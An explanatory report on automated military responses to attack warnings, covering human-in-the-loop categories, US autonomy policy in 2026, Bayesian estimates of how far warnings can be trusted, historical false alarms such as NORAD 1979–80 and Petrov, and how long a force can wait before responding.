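# Automated responses to attack warnings: waiting times, pre-emption rules and joint testing

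## What automated response means and why it is hard to program

An automated response to an attack warning is a military action that software recommends or orders when sensors report an attack, following instructions that people wrote beforehand. The software, called a battle-management algorithm, also combines the sensor data and assesses the threat. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades to shoot down missiles and shells, and more capable versions now advise commanders on a much wider range of decisions. Both kinds are difficult to program because a warning may be false and there may be no time to check it.

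Suppose that, during a crisis between two states, a frigate off a disputed coast detects an object flying low towards it. If the ship's radar antenna stands 20 metres above the sea and the object flies at 10 metres, the curve of the earth hides the object until it is about 31 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 105 seconds, and one three times as fast takes 35. In that time the ship has to identify the object, choose a response and launch an interceptor, and the interceptor has to reach its target. Sailors may die if the ship waits and the object is a missile, but if the ship fires on a jet making a provocative low pass, it has started the fighting. Nuclear forces have longer, but still little time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives 10 to 30 minutes between a warning and the arrival of enemy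 warheads.

The radar's report is a warning: a sensor report or assessment that an attack is under way or about to begin. If nobody has attacked, it is a false alarm, and false alarms have reached nuclear commanders before. A response rule is an instruction, fixed in advance, to take a given action after a given warning, with a set delay and on a named person's authority. The waiting time is the delay before a forceful response. An exchange reaches machine speed when action and reaction are too fast for a person to assess and stop each step.

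### From warning to action

In the first step, detection, the radar picks up an echo stronger than a threshold that engineers chose. A lower threshold catches more missiles, but also more waves and birds. Tracking software then links successive echoes into a path with a speed, a height and a heading. To identify the object, the software compares its path with known profiles and checks whether it answers a coded radio query that friendly aircraft can answer. Next, threat assessment estimates where the object is going, when it would arrive and whether it is hostile. The response rule maps that estimate to an action. A person or a machine then authorises the action, and the weapon fires.

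Real engagements have more steps than this. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a systems-engineering study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides an air-defence engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and kill assessment. Communication is a separate step because the sensor and the weapon are often on different platforms. Kill assessment means checking whether the shot worked, and a mistake either wastes a second interceptor or lets the missile through. The study also lists ways an AI aid could fail during this process: its training data could be faulty or out of date, it could choose the wrong action when a second AI system disagrees with it, or the crew could distrust it and ignore good advice.

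When an early step in the chain makes an error, each later step treats it as fact. By the time an officer sees a symbol marked "hostile missile, 40 seconds", the software has already settled the questions that were open to doubt. People pass errors along in the same way. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan involving Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader. Radio intercepts told him that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that people must keep the lethal decision in ground combat, though he grants that software that flagged contradictions between his inputs might have changed the outcome. The account is one man's recollection, and it supports at least as well the narrower point that human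 approval gives little protection when all the information reaching the person agrees and is wrong.

An operator can intervene at several points in the chain, by correcting an identification, withholding authorisation or, with some weapons, aborting the interceptor in flight. The most important design choice is what the system does if the operator does nothing.

| The person can | Common phrase | If the person does nothing | Closest US category |
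|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Human in the loop | No weapon fires | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto | Human on the loop | The weapon fires | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Only watch | Human out of the loop | The weapon fires, and nobody can stop it in time | Autonomous |

The categories in the table become harder to tell apart as time gets short. If the interceptor leaves after four seconds and an officer needs ten to understand the screen, the officer has a formal veto but can't use it in time. Writers add to the confusion by using the categories loosely, a complaint published in July 2026 in Just Security, a national-security law journal.

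### Striking first and striking back

So far, the frigate has only tried to shoot down the object approaching it. If its commander or software could also strike the launchers on the coast, the timing of that strike and the evidence for it would determine what kind of act it was.

If the missiles are already in the air or have landed, a strike on the launchers is return fire. If the frigate hits the launchers because they seem about to fire, that is pre-emption, which means striking first because an enemy attack is believed to be imminent. If the state bombs the missile factory because it expects to face a stronger enemy in five years, that is preventive war. The three also depend on different evidence. Return fire responds to an event that sensors can record. Pre-emption relies on a forecast of what other people are about to do, and sensors can support that forecast but cannot observe the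 future act. Preventive war relies on a political judgement about years to come, for which radar tracks provide no evidence. A battle-management algorithm could therefore include a rule for return fire and, with far more risk, a rule for pre-emption. It should not include one for preventive war, and a designer should make sure that it cannot treat a long-range forecast of hostility as a warning.

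Launch on warning is a kind of return fire that does not fit neatly into this scheme. It means firing back after sensors report an attack but before any weapon has landed. The side that launches believes it is responding to an attack, but if the warning was false, it has struck first. Software can therefore distinguish return fire from a first strike no more reliably than it can distinguish a true warning from a false one. Riding out an attack avoids this error, but it means accepting the first blow before deciding what to do. The choice between these policies is discussed later.

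These distinctions affect crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer draw their concept of it from a 1985 study of nuclear forces by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The office considered a weapon destabilising if it added incentives to attack, especially to attack quickly, before leaders could gather reliable information and weigh their options. Response rules should be judged the same way, because a rule that triggers fire within seconds gives the other side a reason to fire even sooner. The problem grows when both sides use such rules, or swarms of drones that follow them.

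### What is already automatic

The oldest automatic responses are close-range defences. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on a ship's deck, and the Army's Patriot missile battery both have modes that let them fire without an operator approving each shot. Altmann and Sauer explain that militaries accepted this because missiles and mortar shells can arrive before a person can react. The two writers call such weapons automatic rather than autonomous. The weapons stay in one place or ride on a ship or trailer, fire at objects, not people, and repeat programmed actions within tight limits. An autonomous system, in their usage, would operate without supervision in open surroundings and attack many kinds of target.

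The distinction between the two is less clear than it looks, as they admit, because some of the advanced "automatic" systems already target the source of incoming fire. A small change to a rule in the frigate's software can take it from shooting down the missile to shooting at the coast.

Surroundings also matter. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in controlled airspace, where there is little clutter, but he rejects them for streets full of civilians. An uncluttered sky makes it easier for the frigate to identify a jet, but it doesn't help with threat assessment because it doesn't show what the pilot intends.

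Most of the recent growth has been in systems that give advice. The US military's Maven Smart System fuses sensor data, detects and tracks objects and supports commanders' decisions. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. Ukraine's Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, now draws on drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes both systems and predicts that software of this kind will soon select and engage targets without an operator. The paper is less consistent about what has already been fielded. It states in one passage that no country has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself, and in another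 that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Claims about what is "autonomous" today therefore need caution, even when they come from specialists.

Software that only gives advice can still push leaders towards action. Dennis Phua separates warning from interpretation in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Software can classify a pattern and generate options in seconds, but leaders still have to work out whether, for example, an exercise near Taiwan is a political signal, a threat or preparation for war, and that is hard to speed up. Phua argues that governments need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach an interpretation, so faster warnings tend to bring faster precautions, which the other side then has to interpret. He presents this as an argument, not a finding, and says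 that past false alarms do not prove AI will cause new ones. The mechanism is still plausible, and it could operate without autonomous weapons.

US doctrine has begun to anticipate a move from approval to veto, in the table's terms. Bloomberg journalists reviewed an unpublished revision of the targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, and NDTV carried their report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible, since the manual describes a possible future and the official described the present, but they would lead a designer to build different systems.

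### The American rules at the end of 2026

The main public text on these questions in the United States is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected an army general on this point when the 2012 version was in force. The directive does require three senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three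 to do so again before it enters service.

Four exemptions from that review matter here. The first two are for semi-autonomous weapons and for autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The third is for operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms by intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that the targets are objects. It covers the frigate's interceptors but not a rule that fires at the coast, because hitting a launcher is not interception. The fourth is for operator-supervised systems that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again against objects. Its wording does not mention interception, so on a plain reading it leaves more room for shooting back.

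The directive also requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended to break it off or request more input from the operator. For an interceptor with only half a minute to act, requesting input may have the same effect as breaking off.

The directive does not clearly cover battle-management software. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that fuses data and recommends targets could be classed either way. Bondar and Mande want to widen the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. Just Security argued for tighter definitions without an overhaul. On response rules, Bondar and Mande have the better case, because if the program chooses the target and when to engage it, a review of the missile alone leaves out the component that makes those decisions.

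On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. No new text seems to have come out by early December. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI systems, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. It is doubtful whether people can do this when a system operates at machine speed.

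Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would write the human-judgment standard into law. The draft would require a means of intervention or termination, manual control as a fail-safe, records of how a system chose its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

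Pentagon projects manage the risks of AI unevenly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, since the department has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Meanwhile, the department is building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

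### The designer's dilemma

A frigate's response rule that acts quickly will attack in error, because nobody has time to discover that the track was a jet or a software fault, but a rule that waits may lose the ship. Cruz and colleagues found both hazards in their ship-defence scenario, where faults in an AI system's training data could lead to an incoming hostile attack or to an attack on non-hostiles. Better data reduces both hazards, while changing the delay reduces one and increases the other.

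The trade-off is less severe for some actions than for others. Firing an interceptor at a decoy wastes one interceptor, while striking the coast after a false alarm may start a war. So a designer can reasonably let the ship defend itself within seconds and still require a wait of minutes, or a head of government's approval, before any strike on the launchers. But an interceptor that hits an aircraft with people aboard is a grave error in itself and may look to the other side like the first shot.

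Competition pushes militaries towards rules that respond quickly. In 2016 Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only "in things that go faster than human reaction time", but conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the current secretary, said of the pace of development that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That is not a policy on when to fire, but a department that accepts imperfect systems in order to field them sooner will have more errors for its response rules to handle.

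The designer first needs to estimate how likely a given warning is to be true, since every later choice depends on that estimate. The next step is to set the waiting time, based on how long the force can safely keep checking the warning and what it would gain by doing so. Only then does it make sense to choose a response, which can range from absorbing a first strike to striking first. A rule that looks safe alone may behave badly against an opponent's rule, so designers must test the two against each other on paper and in simulation. Each state can do much of this testing by itself, but it cannot learn alone how the rival's real system behaves. For that, the two sides would have to agree on safer rules and then test them together.

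## Estimating how far a warning can be trusted

A sensor that detects 99 attacks out of 100 can still be wrong almost every time it gives a warning. Attacks are very rare, and the sensor can give a false warning in any hour without one. The designer of a response rule therefore learns little about a particular warning from a high detection rate alone, and needs Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

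### Working out the probability

The rule takes three inputs, all for the same stretch of time, here one hour. Call the chance that an attack begins in that hour *p*. Call the chance that the sensor gives a warning if there is an attack *d*, and the chance that it gives one if there is no attack *f*. True warnings then turn up with probability *p* × *d*, and false ones with probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. The probability that a given warning is true is the share of true warnings among all warnings:

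P(attack | warning) = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In an invented example, an early-warning satellite detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm each hour. The chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 each hour. Over 100 million hours, there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the satellite would detect 990, and about 100,000 false alarms. Just under 1% of its roughly 101,000 warnings would be true. The example probably overstates how far the satellite's warnings can be trusted, because it assumes an attack about every eleven years.

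Writing the same rule in odds makes it easier to add a second sensor. The odds of an attack after a warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *d*/*f*. The satellite's ratio is 990, so its warning raises the odds from about 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 100. A ground radar that detects 99% of attacks and gives a false report 1% of the time has a ratio of 99. If the radar also reports missiles, and its errors are independent of the satellite's, the odds rise to about even, or a probability of about 50%.

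Most of that gain disappears if the two sensors tend to be wrong together. Suppose that half of the satellite's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the radar, such as a fault in a computer that handles both. When the satellite is wrong, the radar then agrees with it about half the time instead of 1% of the time. The radar's ratio drops from 99 to about 2, and the probability of an attack is about 2%, hardly higher than with the satellite alone.

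| What the sensors report | Calm (attack chance 1 in 100,000 an hour) | Crisis (1 in 1,000 an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite warns, no radar report yet | 1% | 50% |
| Both warn, independent errors | 50% | 99% |
| Both warn, half of the satellite's false alarms also trigger the radar | 2% | 66% |
| Satellite warns, radar looks and finds nothing, independent errors | 0.01% | 1% |

### Why fear makes the same signal more persuasive

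The satellite and its signal are the same in both columns of the table. The only input that differs is the attack probability before the warning, which changes by a factor of 100, and the odds after the warning change by the same factor. A commander is therefore right to find the same signal far more convincing during a crisis than in a quiet year, provided that the fear of attack is well founded.

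If leaders think an attack is likely partly because the same satellite gave warnings yesterday, they are counting one piece of evidence twice. A crisis also tends to raise the false-alarm rate, since more aircraft are flying, more radars are jamming each other, and operators may lower their detection thresholds. If the rate rises tenfold, to 1 in 100 an hour, a warning in the crisis example is right about 9% of the time, not 50%. If a designer adjusts the attack probability for a crisis but leaves the false-alarm rate at its peacetime value, the software will give warnings far too much weight at the worst moment.

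Nobody can measure the attack probability, either. The satellite's warning is right about once in 10,000 times if that probability is 1 in 10 million an hour, and half the time if it is 1 in 1,000 an hour. A rule that orders a strike whenever the calculated probability passes some threshold therefore depends largely on somebody's political guess, and the designer should check how the rule behaves over the whole range of plausible guesses.

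### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate, because warning centres keep records. After a series of alarms at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, US senators Hart and Goldwater published some of the best records in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They counted 3,703 routine conferences of duty officers in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 held to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, or one about every 89 hours. Four incidents went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and none led to the final stage, which brings in the president. The illustrative rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours lies between the rates of evaluation conferences and threat assessment conferences.

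Two of the four warnings began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered afterwards how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The sensors correctly detected the launch, but the projected path of one missile was wrong. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that its possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

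The alarm of 9 November 1979 came from false data, not a real object. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that test software simulating a Soviet attack got into the regular warning displays, and that NORAD could not reproduce the failure. It describes as a distortion the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape into a live computer. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, all showed a massive attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that this made it look like more than a local glitch. But the agreement between the screens was not evidence of an attack, because they had all received the same false data.

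Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounted what Brzezinski had told him. Odom called to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from waking the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. By then ten fighters were in the air, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, which had left without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the alarm ended when satellite data, checked six minutes after the first response, showed no missiles.

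A faulty 46-cent chip caused false attack warnings in June 1980. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip began turning some of the zeros into twos, and the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles and then 200. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, in less than two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and the alert lasted 33 minutes. Engineers then installed a software change to catch a repeat of the error, but it failed on 6 June, and crews started their engines again.

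Duty officers recognised both alarms as false within minutes. Hart and Goldwater explain that on 3 June the officers had three clues: the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were getting different numbers. The officers could check the sensors because satellites and some radars sent data straight to every command post as well as through NORAD. One later remedy was a small change to a response rule. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Under the new instructions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed under most conditions.

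The senators concluded that people had caught the machine's mistake and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Brown likewise assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent anything irretrievable. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officials might have been jumpier if relations with Moscow had been worse, or if Soviet missile tests had taken place at the same time. The table suggests that a simultaneous test is the more serious worry. Even in a crisis, an independent sensor that detects nothing lowers the probability of attack to about 1%. A real test launch at the wrong moment would have removed that check, because the sensors would have detected a missile.

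### The Soviet and Russian alarms

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, a short biography of the duty officer, notes that fear of war was high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* attributes the false alarm to sunlight glinting off the tops of clouds. Petrov judged the report false in less than five minutes, "largely on a guess" in the words of Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, after an alert had gone automatically to the general staff. An article held by the National Security Archive adds that he could not be certain until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed.

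Petrov's main reason was that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. In Bayes' rule, this means *d* should be the chance that an attack would produce this particular warning, not just any warning. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin so small, the chance that the crisis warning in the example is real falls from 50% to about 1%. The argument is powerful, but it depends on an assumption about the enemy's war plan, and an enemy who knew of that assumption could start with five missiles on purpose. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says that he also distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar could not have detected real missiles until minutes later, so the lack of a detection at the start was no evidence either way. Most of this history comes from Petrov himself, and the retellings differ on whether he reported a false alarm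 to his superiors or told them nothing.

In January 1995 Russian radar operators tracked a large rocket rising off Norway that resembled a missile fired from a submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. The sensors had worked, but Norway's advance notice of the launch had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders had a few minutes to decide what the rocket was, and continued tracking showed that it was not heading for Russia. How close they came to a launch is disputed. RSIS cites the episode to support its distinction between warning and interpretation.

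A misreading nearly led to the use of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. US warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, and its crew, out of contact with Moscow for two days, thought the Americans were trying to sink them. Leys recounts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* how Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused the consent that Soviet procedure required to fire the torpedo. Arkhipov had heard the same explosions as the others but interpreted them differently.

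### Aircraft shot down by mistake

None of these alarms led anyone to fire. Air-defence crews have less time and meet far more objects, and their errors have killed people. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Its combat system had correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to misread accurate data. The crew radioed warnings and got no answer, but they should have treated the silence as weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile, because airline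 pilots busy with a departure might not answer either.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent a coded radio query to identify it and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the software would probably have changed its classification if the crew had held fire, because the jet's flight path was changing. The base rate should also have made the crew doubt the classification, because coalition aircraft were flying tens of thousands of sorties and Iraq was firing few missiles. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

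### What machine learning changes

Most of the systems in these cases followed rules that engineers had written by hand. Machine-learning software derives its own rules from examples, so it can help combine infrared, radar and other data whose relationships nobody can write down. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report an argument that such systems could make early warning more accurate and timely, giving leaders more time to think. In the formula, greater accuracy would raise *d*, lower *f*, or both.

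A warning system's false alarm rate is easier to estimate than its detection rate. About 3,000 hours, or four months, without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that a system gives fewer than one per 1,000 hours. To show with the same confidence that it detects more than 99% of attacks, it would have to detect about 300 in a row, and no such set of real nuclear attacks exists. Test launches can provide some of the data, but engineers have to simulate the rest, for example on newer missiles or on failures of the warning system itself (Hruby and Miller, 2021, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*). A simulated attack reflects its designer's assumptions about what an attack looks like, and a model can fail abruptly in situations its training did not cover.

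Confidence scores can also mislead when the model works well. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and its scores are exactly right for that mixture. A score of 99% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. In a calm hour, when the probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the same evidence makes an attack about 0.1% likely. An officer who sees "99%" and takes it for the chance of an attack overestimates that chance about a thousandfold. Misplaced machine confidence predates machine learning. In All That's Interesting's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who 'Saved The World'*, Petrov recalls that the satellites reported the launches "with the highest degree of certainty".

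An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or model false inputs, and data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which a model learns. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe inputs that lead neural networks to misidentify false data with high confidence. They knew of no solution to this weakness. Hruby and Miller add that poisoning is often hard to detect until the model has made a mistake. They want militaries to test models against both spoofing and poisoning before deployment and keep checking them afterwards, but in 2021 they considered the testing methods to be at a very early stage.

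Deception also makes the false-alarm rate less reliable. Accidental false alarms can happen at any time, but someone who can cause them at will can wait for a crisis, when a single warning is most persuasive. They can also cause so many that operators stop reacting, and then attack. In 1980, Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead crews to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data, but left the question open.

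People are supposed to catch these errors, but they may defer to the machine instead, which is known as automation bias. A human check adds information only if the person approves true warnings more often than false ones. Approval from an operator who accepts whatever the screen recommends has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Horowitz and colleagues fear that users will defer in this way in a crisis. A US review of the Patriot losses found that the system operated largely automatically and that training had taught crews to trust it. But on the *Vincennes* the crew was wrong even though the machine was right, so telling operators to be sceptical of software is not enough. They also need a second source to compare it with, and practice in noticing when the two disagree.

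### Whether more sensors would prevent most false alarms

Buying more and better sensors seems likely to make warnings more trustworthy. If a third sensor were as good as the radar and its errors were independent, three matching reports in a calm hour would make an attack about 99% likely. Past alarms also give some support for this approach. A second source that showed no missiles ended the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The 3,703 routine conferences were held because sensors had picked up a physical phenomenon or because operators had reconfigured them, and better sensors would presumably have made many of those meetings unnecessary.

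But shared causes of error limit how much extra sensors can help. If half of the satellite's false alarms come from something that triggers every sensor, then all the sensors will raise a false alarm together once in 2,000 hours, however many there are. With a real attack once in 100,000 hours, an alarm from every sensor still means an attack only about 2% of the time. To reach 50%, the designer has to make the shared false alarms as rare as attacks. Adding sensors that report through the same computer does not help, and neither does adding models trained on the same simulated attacks, since those models are likely to make the same mistakes.

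Better sensors would not have prevented most of the dangerous cases. In November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors were working, and the errors arose in the computers behind them. The *Vincennes* had accurate data. The Norwegian rocket, the Soviet training launches and the depth charges around B-59 were all real, and the danger came from how people or software interpreted them. Better sensors or identification equipment might have prevented the alarms of October 1979 and September 1983 and the loss of the Tornado. The claim that better sensors would prevent false alarms is therefore plausible for the many that duty officers dismiss in minutes, but weak for the few that have frightened governments. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985 testimony by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that false events had continued after NORAD's repairs, which included a separate test centre that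 cost $16 million.

A designer who adds sensors must also choose how to combine them. If any one sensor can trigger a response, their false alarms add up, whereas if all must agree, their misses do. For example, three sensors that each detect 99% of attacks, and miss independently, will jointly confirm only 97%. A designer can reasonably use the first arrangement to alert people and the second to permit a strike. Money is better spent on keeping the sensors separate than on adding more of them. Separate sensors use different physical principles, computers and software, and each has a direct line to the person who decides. Even then, if a second sensor detects nothing, that is evidence against an attack only once the sensor has had enough time to detect one.

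## Setting the waiting time

A second sensor can help identify a false warning only if the system waits long enough to receive its reading before responding. The wait must be limited, because an interceptor launched too late will miss, and an enemy warhead may destroy a missile still in its silo. The designer first works out the longest the force could wait and still respond effectively, and then how much of that time is worth using.

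### Drawing up a time budget

The budget starts with the time between the enemy's launch and the impact. The designer subtracts the time it takes to detect the weapon, assess it, pass on the warning and the orders, and carry out the response:

longest wait = time to impact − detection − assessment − communication − execution

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, estimated how long the American warning system of the time would give the president to decide whether to launch. A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Within two minutes, a satellite would detect the heat of its engine and report a launch point and direction, and the system would take another 30 seconds to classify the launch as a threat. Radar would confirm the launch 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after it happened, and NORAD's commander would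 take 30 seconds to state how confident he was. Sending, checking and carrying out a launch order would take at least three minutes, though Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic, to allow for shock and confusion. That would leave the president 14 to 21 minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US warning still draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites.

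A missile from a submarine 1,000 miles offshore would arrive in about 12 minutes. The other steps take as long as they would for a missile with a longer flight, so the president has at most three minutes to decide. If the radar detects the missile late, the deadline for a launch order passes before anyone can brief the president.

Other estimates for the land-based missile are much shorter. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts give the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, puts it at two or three minutes at best. The flight time is about the same in all three estimates, so the difference comes from how much of it the other steps take. Marsh's figure is probably too high, because she allows only about a minute for each conference of officers, and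 nobody has had to keep that pace during a real attack. Faster satellite detection would not change the total much, because Global Zero (2020), a campaign group, puts the first detection at one minute after launch, only a minute earlier than in Marsh's estimate.

The frigate's available time is measured in seconds. Suppose that it must hit an incoming missile at least 5 kilometres away, that tracking and identification take 10 seconds, and that launching the interceptor and flying it to the target take another 12. A sea-skimming missile that crosses the radar horizon at 31 kilometres and flies at 300 metres per second reaches the 5-kilometre line after 87 seconds, so the crew can wait 65 seconds before launching. If the missile flies three times as fast, they can wait only 7 seconds.

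| Threat | Time available | Detection, assessment, communication | Execution | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile, another continent (Marsh) | 30 min | 6–10 min | 3–6 min | 14–21 min |
| Submarine missile, 1,000 miles away (Marsh) | 12 min | 6–10 min | 3–6 min | 0–3 min |
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s (illustrative) | 87 s | 10 s | 12 s | 65 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, 900 m/s (illustrative) | 29 s | 10 s | 12 s | 7 s |
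| Drone 300 m away, flying at 100 m/s (illustrative) | 3 s | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |

Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, can leave more time to respond than slower ones. They usually fly high, so the horizon hides them for less of their flight. A radar that detects one 300 kilometres away, approaching at 1,700 metres per second, gives almost three minutes' warning, more than the frigate gets against the slower sea-skimmer. But because the weapon can manoeuvre, the crew may not know until late whether it is heading for them, and assessment takes up more of the available time.

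Opposing drones a few hundred metres apart are the hardest case. A projectile fired at 900 metres per second crosses 300 metres in a third of a second. Altmann and Sauer expect that the software of swarms this close together would have to evade or counter-attack within a split second. Bombers and cruise missiles can give several hours' warning. No single waiting time could suit all of these threats, and a rule for close drones can't include a human check.

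### When to act without waiting

Suppose for now that the commander has to decide immediately. Let *P* be the probability that the attack is real, *C* the cost of reacting to a false alarm, and *L* the loss from not reacting to a real attack. Reacting has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *C*, because it is a mistake only if the alarm is false. Not reacting has an expected cost of *P* × *L*. Reacting is the cheaper choice when (1 − *P*) × *C* is less than *P* × *L*, which rearranges to:

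*P* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 100 and *L* is 150, the threshold is 100/250, or 40%. The units do not matter, since only the ratio of *C* to *L* affects the result.

Actions with a low *C* should have a low threshold. Soldiers who run to a shelter after a false warning lose little, so it makes sense to warn them on weak evidence. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the instruction, which governs American missile warning, takes this approach. It allows some false warnings to forces in a regional theatre in exchange for more time to alert them.

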